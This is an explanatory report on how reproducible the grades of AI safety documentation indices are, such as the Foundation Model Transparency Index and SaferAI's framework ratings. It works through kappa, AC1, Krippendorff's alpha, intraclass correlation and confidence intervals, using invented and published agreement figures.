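# Inter-Rater Agreement and Reproducibility of AI Safety Documentation Grades

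## What is graded, and what it means for a grade to be reproducible

AI developers publish two main kinds of document about the safety of their most capable models. A model report, which many developers call a system card, comes out with a particular model and describes what the model can do, which risks the developer tested for and which safeguards it put in place. A safety framework is a standing company policy on how the developer identifies, measures and limits severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that violates its own framework now faces fines of up to $1 million per violation. There is no widely used standard for how a model report should document tests for dangerous capabilities, and developers differ a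 good deal in what they write down.

Several outside groups grade this material. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project of researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Its third edition covers 13 companies (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts give nine companies letter grades in six areas of safety practice. The research organization SaferAI rates safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for twelve companies. A 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, which Wan and colleagues cite, looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept their voluntary commitments to the Biden White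 House.

SaferAI gave Anthropic's framework 34%. Whether another group would have given it the same grade depends on a series of choices graders make in turning the document into a grade.

### From document to grade

Raters base their scores on an evidence set, a collection of documents fixed at a stated date. The date can determine which version of a document they read. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, from May 2025. Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until June 3, 2026, considered that version and urged the company to reverse its retreat on pause commitments. Two people reading "Anthropic's safety framework" in 2026 could therefore have read different texts. The range of documents also matters. SaferAI based its 2024 ratings on everything a company had published. For the later round,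 its researchers read only the frameworks, partly because the wider search could favor companies that publish a lot.

Raters, who may be people or programs, then score the evidence on each item, or question, in the grading scheme. Presence items are yes-or-no questions about whether the company discloses a piece of information. Adequacy items are questions about whether a disclosure or practice is good enough, and raters answer them using the scheme's scale. SaferAI's raters choose among seven levels from 0% to 100%, and Stelling and colleagues concede that the boundary between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always sharp.

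Yes-or-no items also require someone to decide what earns a yes. Until 2024, the Transparency Index team gave a point for any clear description of several model capabilities, even an incomplete one. In 2025 it began to ask for a list of the capabilities that the developer had specifically optimized for in post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of data, so a company could lose the point even if it disclosed as much as before. Only 9 of the 100 items stayed the same in the 2025 revision, and the mean score fell by 17 points that year, according to Stanford CRFM's summary page for the project, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). A reader can't tell from the totals alone how much of the drop came from reduced transparency and how much from a harder test.

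When raters differ, someone has to settle on a single score, a step called adjudication. The Transparency Index team uses double scoring, in which two members score every item independently and then discuss their differences until they agree. In 2025 they differed on 138 of 1,300 scores, or 10.6 per company. Each item is worth one point out of 100, so the average company's score after this step would have been 10.6 points higher if every disagreement had been settled at the higher score rather than the lower one. At SaferAI, one researcher first scored three of the four parts of its scheme and a second researcher scored the fourth, then two colleagues reviewed all the scores. Such review catches errors, but it doesn't produce independent scores, because the reviewers start from a colleague's score.

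Some graders also let companies respond to their draft scores. The Transparency Index team did this, and Wan and colleagues report that the average score rose by 9.71 points as a result, with AI21 Labs gaining 19. The final mean was 40.69, so nearly a quarter of the average company's points were added after the first scoring. Part of the rise came from correcting the raters' mistakes and part from companies disclosing more, so the grading changed the record being graded. The study of the White House commitments had found that 11 of 16 companies said nothing publicly about how they protect their models' weights (the trained parameters) from theft. Wan and colleagues found that 8 of their 13 companies disclosed such measures, and they attribute the improvement to new disclosures that their project prompted. The two samples differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

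The scores are then combined into a total. The Transparency Index counts points, while SaferAI averages four equally weighted parts. In SaferAI's total, Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34% to 33%, largely because it scored 49% on risk governance and OpenAI scored 35%. If governance had half the weight of each other part, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 32%, even with every rater's score unchanged.

A letter grade adds one more conversion. The Future of Life Institute counts an A as 4 points, a B as 3 and so on down to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades. If all seven reviewers grade a company and one moves from a C to a B, the average rises by a seventh of a point. This would usually leave the published letter unchanged, but would raise it if the average had been just below a boundary.

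### Repeatability, agreement, reproducibility and validity

"Would the grade come out the same?" can mean several things, and evidence on one of them is often weak evidence on the others.

A grade is repeatable if the same rater, given the same evidence a month later, gives the same score. One item in the Transparency Index covers whether a company discloses how outside researchers can get free credits for using its model. To earn the point, a company with a credit program must state where to apply, how it selects people and the time frame for its decisions. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the raters accept as a time frame that Anthropic evaluates submissions on the first Monday of each month. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the evidence includes a statement that OpenAI reviews applications once every three months, yet the raters write that the company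 does not disclose its policy on timing. OpenAI's zero may still be correct, since the raters found no selection criteria either, but the two readings of "time frame" are hard to reconcile. Either one person made both readings and was not repeatable on this point, or two raters disagreed with each other. Only a deliberate re-scoring would distinguish these cases.

Inter-rater agreement is how closely two people's scores match when they score the same evidence set without consulting each other. The 2025 Transparency Index reports that its two raters gave the same score 89.4% of the time. How impressive that is depends on how often they would have matched by chance, which has to be calculated separately.

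Reproducibility by another team is a harder test, because the second team does its own search. Wan and colleagues came close to such a test on six companies that had not submitted reports of their own. While team members looked for evidence by hand, a program built on Anthropic's Claude 4 searched independently under the same limits on sources. Of the 100 items per company, the program found more relevant information than the people on an average of 13, and the people found more on 8. The evidence therefore differed on about a fifth of the items. The scores might not differ as often, since an extra document need not earn a point, and a second team of people might miss different things than a program does. Still, a high rate of agreement between colleagues who share one set of documents would not reveal a gap like this. The Foundation Model Transparency Index team describes its own scores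 as the only validated ones, so a rival result would have no official standing. It does publish its scores and the evidence for each company, so a second team can trace where its results differ.

A score is valid if it measures what it claims to measure. The item on researcher credits is again a good example. OpenAI scores zero on it, although it describes two programs open to outside applicants, one worth up to $1,000 per researcher. IBM earns the point. According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, it offers credits to academics in a joint laboratory with MIT and, by invitation, to selected commercial partners, but has no process for the general public. Both scores may be defensible under the rules, since a company can earn the point even by stating that it grants no credits. The item measures how clearly a company describes its policy, so it would be a mistake to read the point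 as a sign that researchers can get access, however well the raters agree.

Agreement does not show that a grade is right. If two raters work from a folder that lacks the one document that would earn the point, both will record a zero and the agreement figure will go up. This worry is realistic because Wan and colleagues say that the errors in their hand-gathered reports were mainly failures to find relevant information. The 9.71-point rise in scores after companies replied also came despite 89.4% agreement between raters. Some of that rise was due to new disclosure, but the raters' agreement had plainly not settled the grades.

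### One item, three ways to disagree

One item in the Transparency Index shows how graders can come to disagree. It asks whether a developer discloses "code and prompts to allow for an external reproduction" of its risk evaluations, which are its tests for dangerous or harmful behavior. Reproduction here means outsiders repeating the developer's tests, which is different from reproducing the grade. In 2025 only IBM got the point. The zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI are more instructive because both companies had some relevant material to show.

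Raters may have found different documents. OpenAI pointed to two public repositories of evaluation code. A rater who had read only the model report might have missed them and recorded that the company disclosed nothing. The Index raters checked the repositories and still gave a zero because they "do not seem to cover" certain tests, such as Cyber Range. As "seem" indicates, the raters were not certain, and another rater who found the missing code elsewhere would have reason to reconsider the score.

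Raters may also read the item differently. An outsider must be able to reproduce all of the risk evaluations, but this requirement appears only in the scoring note beneath the question, and a rater who works from the question alone could easily give credit for a few. Even with the note, raters have to decide which tests count as risk evaluations. Anthropic's report lists results on bias, jailbreaks, sabotage, reward hacking, biology and hacking, among others, and a test of hacking skill could be considered an evaluation of risk or of capability. The requirement is harder to meet if a rater counts more of these tests as risk evaluations.

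The remaining source of disagreement is how much a developer must disclose to earn a point. Anthropic told the Index team that some of its tests are public, including a standard benchmark for bias, and that it keeps others private because publishing them could create safety risks or let the questions leak into training data. Two raters who accept this explanation can still disagree about the grade. One may think a company should not lose a point for withholding something dangerous, while the other may object that outsiders still cannot check the results. The rules favor the second rater here, but the standard varies between items. For the neighboring item on whether a developer evaluates risks, tests covering a majority of the stated risks are enough. The item on capability evaluations allows for an incomplete set, and the one on outside access to training data lets raters accept a justified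 exception. A tired rater could apply one item's standard to another by mistake.

Earlier editions of the Index had an unclear standard for what counted as reproducible, Wan and colleagues write, so the team tightened this item in 2025 to require open-source code and prompts. A strict rule should make raters agree more often, because "some but not all" now has a definite answer, but a company that opens half its tests gets the same zero as one that opens none. Anthropic objected to this kind of all-or-nothing scoring on another item, which bundles five basic facts about a model, and asked the team either to award the point or to split the item. Splitting would recover the lost detail and give raters several narrow questions instead of a broad one. But grading would take longer, and someone would still have to decide how much each part should count.

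## Choosing and calculating a measure of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters gave the same score. It is easy to calculate for all-or-nothing items because the two scores either match or don't. However, some matches happen by chance, and how many depends on the grading scheme. Two raters who picked scores at random would match on about half of the items on a yes-or-no scheme, but only about one in seven on SaferAI's seven-level scale. Agreement of 60% is therefore poor on a yes-or-no scheme but quite respectable on a seven-level one.

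Statisticians have proposed many measures that try to correct for agreement by chance. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) mentions a comparison of 43 for unordered categories alone. A grader of AI documentation needs only a few of them, and the choice depends mostly on whether the scores are yes-or-no answers, ordered grades or numbers.

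All of these measures require scores that the raters recorded before discussing them. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, warns that raters who discuss how to read the instructions, or settle doubts by consensus, produce "deceptively higher" agreement that no longer shows whether other people could repeat the work. Adjudication removes every disagreement, so a team that keeps only its final scores can't calculate agreement.

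### Kappa for yes-or-no items

For two raters and unordered categories, the usual correction for luck is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa is (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed proportion of agreement and Pe is the proportion expected by chance. It measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative if raters agree less often than chance predicts.

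Cohen calculates Pe by assuming that each rater says yes at their usual rate, regardless of the item. If rater A says yes to a share *a* of the items and rater B to a share *b*, they would both say yes by chance on a share *ab* of the items and both say no on a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Pe is the sum of these two shares.

Quill and Vault are invented developers. Quill discloses a fair amount, and Vault discloses little. Raters A and B score each developer's model report on the same 100 presence items.

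| | Quill | Vault |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say yes | 30 | 3 |
| Both raters say no | 55 | 82 |
| Only A says yes | 9 | 9 |
| Only B says yes | 6 | 6 |
| Percent agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 53% | 81% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.20 |

On Quill's report, A says yes 39 times and B 36 times. Chance agreement is 0.39 × 0.36 + 0.61 × 0.64, or about 0.531, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.531) / (1 − 0.531), or 0.68. On Vault's report, A says yes 12 times and B 9 times. Chance agreement is 0.12 × 0.09 + 0.88 × 0.91, or about 0.812, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812), or only 0.20.

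The raters disagreed on 15 items in both cases, but "yes" was rarer on Vault's report, which produces what statisticians call the prevalence effect. Two people who write "no" nearly everywhere will match on most items whether or not they read carefully. On Vault's report, chance alone would produce 81% agreement, and the raters exceeded that by only about four of the possible 19 percentage points.

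This matters for real indices because developers differ widely in how much they disclose. In the first edition of the Transparency Index, in 2023, Stanford CRFM gave Meta 54 points out of 100 and Amazon 12, with a mean of 37. Quill is close to that mean and Vault is close to Amazon. An index that publishes one kappa for all its companies, as the Transparency Index did that year, combines companies with very different scores. Pooling the scores for Quill and Vault gives a kappa of 0.59, which does not describe the agreement on either company.

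### Is the prevalence effect a flaw?

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two raters look for a trait in 125 people. Both find it in 118 and they disagree about the other 7. Agreement is 94.4%, yet kappa is slightly below zero. Gwet considers this a paradox caused by a bad estimate of chance agreement.

Gwet's alternative starts from a model of how raters work. On each case, a rater either knows the right answer or tosses a coin. Luck can produce a match only where at least one of them tossed a coin, and then it does so half the time. Nobody can see which answers were guesses, so Gwet estimates the share of guessing from how evenly the scores divide. If *p* is the average share of yeses across the two raters, the estimate is 4*p*(1 − *p*). It reaches 1 when yeses and noes are equally common and falls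 toward 0 when nearly all the scores are the same. Half of it gives the chance agreement:

AC1 = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), with Pe = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

For Quill, *p* is 0.375, chance agreement is 0.47 and AC1 is 0.72. For Vault, *p* is 0.105, chance agreement is 0.19 and AC1 is 0.82. Vault, which had a very low kappa, has the higher AC1. Gwet also simulated raters who guessed on 5% of cases, in a population where 95% had the trait. In that simulation, kappa underestimated the true reliability by 32% to 39%, and AC1 by less than 1%.

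In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey for researchers who label text, Artstein and Poesio defend kappa's behavior. They define reliability as the ability to tell categories apart, and if one category is very common, raters can agree on nearly every item without telling the categories apart. The test is then whether they agree on the rare category. Artstein and Poesio show that when yeses are rare, kappa is close to the share of one rater's yeses that the other rater also gave. On Vault's report the raters gave 21 yeses in total, and only 6 of those, two for each of three items, matched a yes from the other rater. That is 29%, compared with 80% for Quill. This argument also changes how to read Gwet's example of 125 people, because whenever either rater thought that someone lacked the trait, the other disagreed.

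Gwet's simulation follows Gwet's own model, so it can't show that the model suits a given task, and there is reason to doubt that it suits this one. Two graders who differ over whether publishing half the test code makes an evaluation reproducible are each sure of a different reading, rather than guessing. AC1 also treats lopsided scores as a sign that raters seldom guessed, but a careless rater who writes "no" almost everywhere would produce the same scores. If two raters each marked ten of 100 items "yes" at random, without opening the document, they should match on about 82 items. Kappa would be about 0 and AC1 about 0.78.

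For graders who publish item-by-item results, then, the fall in kappa seems to be useful information rather than a defect. A reader who sees a yes for Vault wants to know whether another rater would also have given a yes, and usually another rater would not have.

The invented tables exaggerate how easily kappa falls, because they hold the number of disagreements at 15, while real disagreements may become rarer as companies disclose less. Suppose raters' only mistake is to overlook disclosures, which Wan and colleagues named as the main error in their hand-gathered reports. If each rater independently misses a fifth of what a company discloses and never awards an undeserved point, agreement is 87% for a company that discloses 40 of the 100 things and 97% for one that discloses 10. Kappa also rises, from 0.71 to 0.78. Occasional oversights therefore don't produce a figure like Vault's. The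 raters would have to miss most of what the company disclosed, or award points based on interpretations that the other would reject, and either problem would be worth investigating.

With two raters and yes-or-no items, the four counts for each company are the most useful thing to publish. Readers can use them to quickly calculate percent agreement, kappa and AC1, or another measure they prefer.

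### Weighted kappa for ordered grades

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike. That suits yes-or-no items, but on SaferAI's scale a disagreement between 25% and 50% is a much smaller matter than one between 0% and 100%. Weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, takes the size of the gap into account:

κw = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average distance between the two raters' scores on the same item. De is the average distance expected by chance if each rater used each grade at their usual rate, without regard to the item. Identical grades have a distance of zero, and the analyst chooses the distance between each pair of different grades.

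Suppose two raters score 100 adequacy items as inadequate, partial or adequate. Each uses the three grades 30, 40 and 30 times, and they agree on 68 items. Ordinary kappa is 0.52, however far apart the grades are on the other 32. If distance is measured in steps, weighted kappa is 0.62 when all 32 disagreements are one step apart, and 0.24 when all 32 are between "inadequate" and "adequate". Many analysts square the distances, which penalizes large gaps more heavily and changes the two values to 0.73 and −0.07.

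The same scores can thus yield 0.52, 0.62 or 0.73, depending on the choice of distances, which has nothing to do with the raters. A grader should set the distances before scoring starts and publish them with the result.

In *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa and the C Ordinal Statistic*, Cicchetti and Fleiss found by simulation that weighted kappa also needs at least 20 to 100 cases, depending on the size of the ordered scale. If two reviewers each gave nine companies one overall letter grade, there would be too few cases.

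### Krippendorff's alpha for panels with gaps

Kappa and its weighted version compare two people who scored everything. Expert panels are rarely so tidy, since one member may skip an area outside their expertise and another may run out of time. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters and tolerates missing scores. It has the same form as weighted kappa:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is a weighted average of the distances between every pair of scores that different raters gave to the same item. An item with four scores supplies six pairs and an item with two supplies one, so the pairs are weighted to make each score count once. De is the average distance between any two of all these scores, regardless of who gave them or to which item.

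*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example with four raters and twelve items. Seven of the 48 possible scores are missing, and one more is excluded because no other rater scored that item, which leaves 40 for the calculation. Treating the five categories as names gives an alpha of 0.74, treating them as ranks gives 0.82, and treating them as evenly spaced numbers gives 0.85. A panel that gives letter grades should normally use the version for ranks. The version for evenly spaced numbers treats the step from D to F as equal to the step from A to B. A panel makes the same assumption when it converts letters to points and averages them.

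The choice can affect the result more than this. Hayes and Krippendorff had five people rate the tone of 40 newspaper articles about a political challenger on a four-point scale from "sure loser" to "likely winner", with 159 of the 200 possible ratings present. Alpha was 0.76 when the categories were treated as ordered and 0.48 when they were treated as unordered, because most disagreements were one step apart.

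They have a second reason for preferring alpha. Kappa estimates chance agreement from each rater's own scores, so it partly discounts a steady difference in severity between raters. Suppose that all 15 disagreements on Quill's report were items where only A said yes. A would then be clearly more generous, with 45 yeses to the other rater's 30, yet kappa would rise from 0.680 to 0.688. Alpha, which pools the two raters' scores before estimating chance agreement, would stay at 0.68. Artstein and Poesio consider the gap too small to matter much in practice, as it is here. But they agree that a measure of whether different raters could reproduce the scores should count a steady difference between raters as disagreement.

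However, the prevalence effect also applies to alpha, which is 0.21 for Vault. Alpha also does not correct for bias in which scores are missing. If panelists leave blank the items they find hardest to judge, the remaining scores will agree better than a full set would have.

### The intraclass correlation for numerical scores

Many readers never look at the items, only at the total. Totals can agree well even when items don't, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel. A and B differed on 15 of Quill's items, but their totals were 39 and 36. A grader who publishes percentages or points should therefore measure agreement on those as well, and the usual tool is the intraclass correlation. In its simplest form for a single rater it is a ratio of variances, variance being a standard measure of how spread out numbers are:

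ICC = company variance / (company variance + rater variance + error variance)

Company variance comes from real differences in the documentation being scored. Rater variance comes from differences in how severely raters grade, and error variance is whatever is left.

Suppose rater A gives five companies 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 points, and rater B gives each of them ten points less. The company variance is 250, the rater variance is 50 and there is no other error, so the intraclass correlation is 250/300, or 0.83. If A instead gives the companies 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44 points, and B again gives each ten less, the rater variance is still 50 but the company variance is only 10, and the intraclass correlation falls to 10/60, or 0.17. This resembles the prevalence effect, in that the same disagreement lowers the correlation more when the companies hardly differ. An intraclass correlation from a varied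 group of companies is therefore a poor guide to how well the same raters would separate the leaders.

Another version of the ICC, which measures consistency, leaves out the rater variance and equals 1 in both examples because A and B rank the companies identically. It is the right choice if only the ranking matters and the same people scored every company. If percentages are published on their own or converted to letters at fixed boundaries, a ten-point difference in severity changes the published result, so the formula should include the rater variance. When a report gives "the ICC" without naming the version, readers cannot tell whether it counts differences in severity between raters.

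For scores on a numerical scale, alpha and the intraclass correlation are closely related. Artstein and Poesio show that alpha then equals 1 minus the ratio of the variance within items to the total variance. Alpha is easier to use when scores are missing, but the intraclass correlation is more informative when a grader wants to know how much of the disagreement comes from differences in severity, which training might reduce.

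### How much averaging helps

Everything so far concerns how well one rater's score stands in for another's. A panel that publishes an average, as the AI Safety Index does, is in a better position, because individual quirks partly cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* raters from the reliability *r* of one:

R = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If a single rater's reliability is 0.5, the average of three raters has a reliability of 1.5/2, or 0.75, and the average of seven has 3.5/4, or about 0.88. The gains shrink quickly, since adding two raters to the first raises reliability by 0.25 and adding four more raises it by only half as much.

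The formula assumes that the raters are interchangeable and that their errors are unrelated. Experts who read the same summary of the evidence, or who come from the same small research community, may well share errors, and averaging does not remove shared errors. The formula also assumes a fixed panel size. If seven people grade one company and four grade another, the two averages aren't equally reliable. If different people grade different companies, a difference in how strictly they grade can be mistaken for a difference in safety.

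An average can also be reliable when the raters disagree a good deal. Seven raters with a reliability of only 0.3 each would produce an average with a reliability of 0.75. Hayes and Krippendorff similarly accept Cronbach's alpha (which is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha) as a measure of how reliable an average is, but not as evidence that the raters agree. A panel should report the reliability of a single rater alongside that of its average, because a reader who wants to know what one other expert would have said needs the single-rater figure.

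### How precise the figure is

A kappa from 100 items is an estimate, and another 100 items of the same kind would give a somewhat different one. The standard error measures how much it would typically vary. A common approximation is:

SE ≈ √(Po(1 − Po) / n) / (1 − Pe)

Here *n* is the number of items. For Quill, the standard error is 0.036/0.469, or 0.076. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 0.53 to 0.83. With ten times as many items (1,000) in the same proportions, the standard error would be 0.024 and the interval would run from 0.63 to 0.73, about a third as wide.

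The approximation works less well when yeses are rare. Gwet reproduces a fuller formula that Joseph Fleiss, Jacob Cohen and B. S. Everitt published in 1969. The two formulas agree to two decimal places for Quill, but for Vault the short formula gives a standard error of 0.19 on 100 items and the fuller one gives 0.14. Even with the smaller standard error, the 95% confidence interval for Vault's kappa runs from −0.07 to 0.47 on 100 items, and from 0.12 to 0.29 on 1,000. The fuller formula also fails on very small samples. In Gwet's simulation with 20 cases and a 95% prevalence, kappa's true variance was nearly five times the formula's average estimate, though with 100 cases the two almost matched.

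Hayes and Krippendorff recommend bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty in Krippendorff's alpha. This means drawing thousands of random samples from the observed pairs of scores, recalculating alpha for each, and measuring the spread of the results. For the newspaper ratings, 10,000 samples gave an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The method also estimates the chance that the true alpha is below a chosen minimum, which was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and 95% for 0.80.

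These intervals assume that items are independent draws from a large pool, and documentation grades tend to violate both parts of that assumption. A rater who misses one document may mis-score five related items at once, and 1,000 scores usually means ten companies with 100 items each, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the formula suggests. Gwet's formulas also include a factor that reduces the variance to zero once every case in the population has a score. In that sense, a team that double scores all its items for all its companies has no sampling error. An interval still makes sense if the reader wants to know how well the same raters would agree on next year's reports.

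The interval doesn't extend to other raters, since Gwet treats the raters in the study as the only ones of interest. An interval of 0.63 to 0.73 for raters A and B therefore doesn't predict how well C and D would agree, and data from a single pair contain almost no information about how much agreement varies from pair to pair.

### Labels and cut-offs

*The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) gives the most familiar way to judge whether a kappa of 0.68 is good. It assigns a verbal label to each range of kappa values.

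| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch did not base these ranges on a study of consequences. They wanted consistent wording for one worked example, and they call the divisions "clearly arbitrary." In the example, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, reviewed the records of 149 Winnipeg patients and 69 New Orleans patients and sorted the patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The results also show how little a label can convey. For the Winnipeg patients, the neurologists chose the same class only 43% of the time, and kappa was about 0.21, but they were within one class of each other 86% of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on whether treatment changes between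 neighboring classes.

The labels also don't carry over from one measure to another, so a grader who switches from kappa to AC1 but keeps the same labels will appear to have improved. On Vault's report, agreement would be "slight" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. The same thing happens with real data. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports that one pair of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a review for radiologists, describes the labels as inappropriate for AC1.

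Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter and come from content analysis, where researchers code texts to draw conclusions from them. Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes him as saying that it is customary to require an alpha of at least 0.800, and that 0.667 is the "lowest conceivable limit" where tentative conclusions are acceptable. Quill's 0.68 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but barely usable by Krippendorff's cut-offs. Its interval on 100 items runs from well below 0.667 to just above 0.800.

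The stricter thresholds are better justified, since they are at least tied to a use, but they are also conventions. Artstein and Poesio trace them to a 1980 textbook in which Krippendorff proposed the 0.67 boundary only cautiously. An influential 1996 article by Jean Carletta introduced both thresholds to computational linguistics, where many researchers treated them as a pass mark. Krippendorff later described even 0.800 as "a pretty low standard". After reviewing a decade of experience, Artstein and Poesio conclude that deciding what counts as adequate agreement is "little more than a black art".

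Low agreement is easier to interpret if the grader works out how much the disagreements could change the published result. On Quill's report the raters agreed on 30 yeses and disputed 15 items, so adjudication could produce any total from 30 to 45. For Vault the range is 3 to 18. The ranges don't overlap, so Quill scores higher however the raters settle their differences, even though Vault's kappa would fail every cut-off above 0.20. The two raters therefore agree well enough for a buyer who only wants to know which developer discloses more. Their grades are much less useful to someone who wants to know whether Vault discloses one particular thing, because 15 of the 18 items that either rater marked yes for Vault are in dispute.

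## Double scoring of yes-or-no items in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides real figures to compare with the invented ones for Quill and Vault. Its team double scored every company in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and reported percent agreement of about 85% in the first two editions and 89.4% in the third. More than half of that rise seems to come from the pattern of company scores, which left raters less to disagree about. The rest could be due to clearer items, better-organized evidence or luck.

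### How the team scores a company

The team grades each company on one flagship model. An item consists of a question, notes on what earns the point and, since 2025, an example of an answer that would earn it. Two team members score every item independently and then settle their differences by discussion. In the first edition, each scorer also recorded sources and a justification for the score.

In *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the journal version of the first edition, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) say they chose yes-or-no scoring partly because a narrow criterion leaves less room for subjective judgment. Disagreements generally arose because one rater had overlooked relevant information or because the raters interpreted the details of an item differently.

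The company then receives the agreed scores, with reasons, and can contest them. In 2023 companies had two weeks to reply and could cite only information that was public by September 15 of that year. In later editions the team also accepted new disclosures, and the exchanges continued by email and video meeting. The team then publishes the final scores. The agreement figures therefore describe the first round of scoring, not the published totals.

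### Company reports replace the search

For the first edition, the team searched for public documents itself. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) explains that searching is expensive, can miss documents, and gives companies no chance to disclose more. It adds that searches often turn up passages that relate to an item only indirectly, which makes the scoring more subjective. For the 2024 edition, the team therefore asked 19 companies to submit reports answering the 100 items directly, and 14 did.

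Companies used these reports, and the exchanges that followed, to publish information for the first time on an average of 16.6 items each, which added 14.2 points to the mean score. The mean rose from 37 to 58 that year with the items unchanged, so new disclosures could account for about two-thirds of the increase. A web search before the process began could not have found this information.

In 2025 the team approached 23 companies, and only seven agreed to submit reports. The team compiled reports on another six from public sources: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. So raters scored some companies on their own answers and others on material the team had gathered.

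### The agreement figures

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Pairs of scores | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,300 |
| Disagreements | 148 | 206 | 138 |
| Disagreements per company | 14.8 | 14.7 | 10.6 |
| Percent agreement | 85.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |
| Mean final score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.67 (published) | about 0.70 (estimated) | 0.75 to 0.78 (estimated) |

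The team published a kappa only for 2023. For the later editions it gives the percent agreement and the number of disagreements, but not how often each rater said yes, which the formula for kappa requires. The two estimates in the table are this report's own and assume that both raters said yes equally often, at a rate close to the published mean score.

The final mean for 2025 was 40.69 points out of 100. Two raters who each said yes at random to 40.69% of the items would agree on 0.4069² + 0.5931², or 51.7%, of them. With observed agreement of 89.4%, kappa would be (0.894 − 0.517) / (1 − 0.517), or 0.78. But the raters scored the items before companies replied, and totals rose by 9.71 points after the replies. Subtracting those points gives a yes rate of about 31% and a kappa of 0.75.

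The estimate for 2024 is steadier, at 0.70 with the final mean and almost the same even if all 14.2 points from new disclosures arrived after the first scoring. The same method gives 0.68 for 2023, close to the 0.67 the team published, so the assumptions probably introduce little error. None of the three editions reaches Krippendorff's cut-off of 0.800, and the first barely exceeds his lower cut-off of 0.667.

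### Why agreement rose in 2025

Raters disagreed on 14.7% of the scores in 2024 and 10.6% in 2025. This drop of 4.1 percentage points could be due to chance. If every score were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 points and chance would be an unlikely explanation, but scores on the same item at different companies aren't independent.

Lower scores may explain part of the rise in agreement, because they can make raters more likely to agree by chance. If two raters awarded points at random, each at the rate given by a company's score, they would disagree half the time for a company with 50 points, 24% of the time at the 14 points that xAI and Midjourney scored, and less than 10% of the time at IBM's 95. This chance disagreement averages 37.6% across the 13 final scores in 2025. For 2024, the published mean and standard deviation imply about 45%. If the 2025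 raters had disagreed less than chance by the same proportion as the 2024 raters, they would have agreed on 87.7% of the scores. By this estimate, the pattern of scores explains about 2.4 percentage points of the 4.1-point rise.

The remaining improvement is modest. When chance agreement is calculated separately for each company, kappa rises from about 0.67 in 2024 to 0.72 in 2025, and the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.03 even under the generous assumption that scores are independent. These kappas are lower than the ones in the table because a pooled kappa is raised by agreement on obvious differences between companies, such as IBM disclosing far more than xAI.

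Much of the change in scores comes from a change in which companies were graded. The nine companies in both editions saw their mean fall only from 55 to 49. The five that left after 2024 had averaged about 63 points, and the four that replaced them averaged about 22. Even the six-point fall among the nine is hard to interpret, because the items had become stricter.

Low scores can't be the whole explanation, though. The mean score was lower in 2023 than in 2025, yet raters in 2023 agreed on only 85.2% of the scores. They were working from scattered public documents, which gave them more chances to overlook something.

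Stricter wording is probably the most obvious explanation, but it describes only some of the changes made to the Index in 2025. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new items that year and derived another 36 from old ones. Many of the changes should make scoring easier because they replaced a vague standard with a specific one, such as asking for the five largest sources of a type of data instead of all of them. Other changes gave raters new things to judge. A developer that lacks some information can now earn the point by naming the party that holds it. If a contract forbids disclosure, the team "generally" awards the point as long as the company is clear about the obligation. The raters were also applying more than half of the items for the first time.

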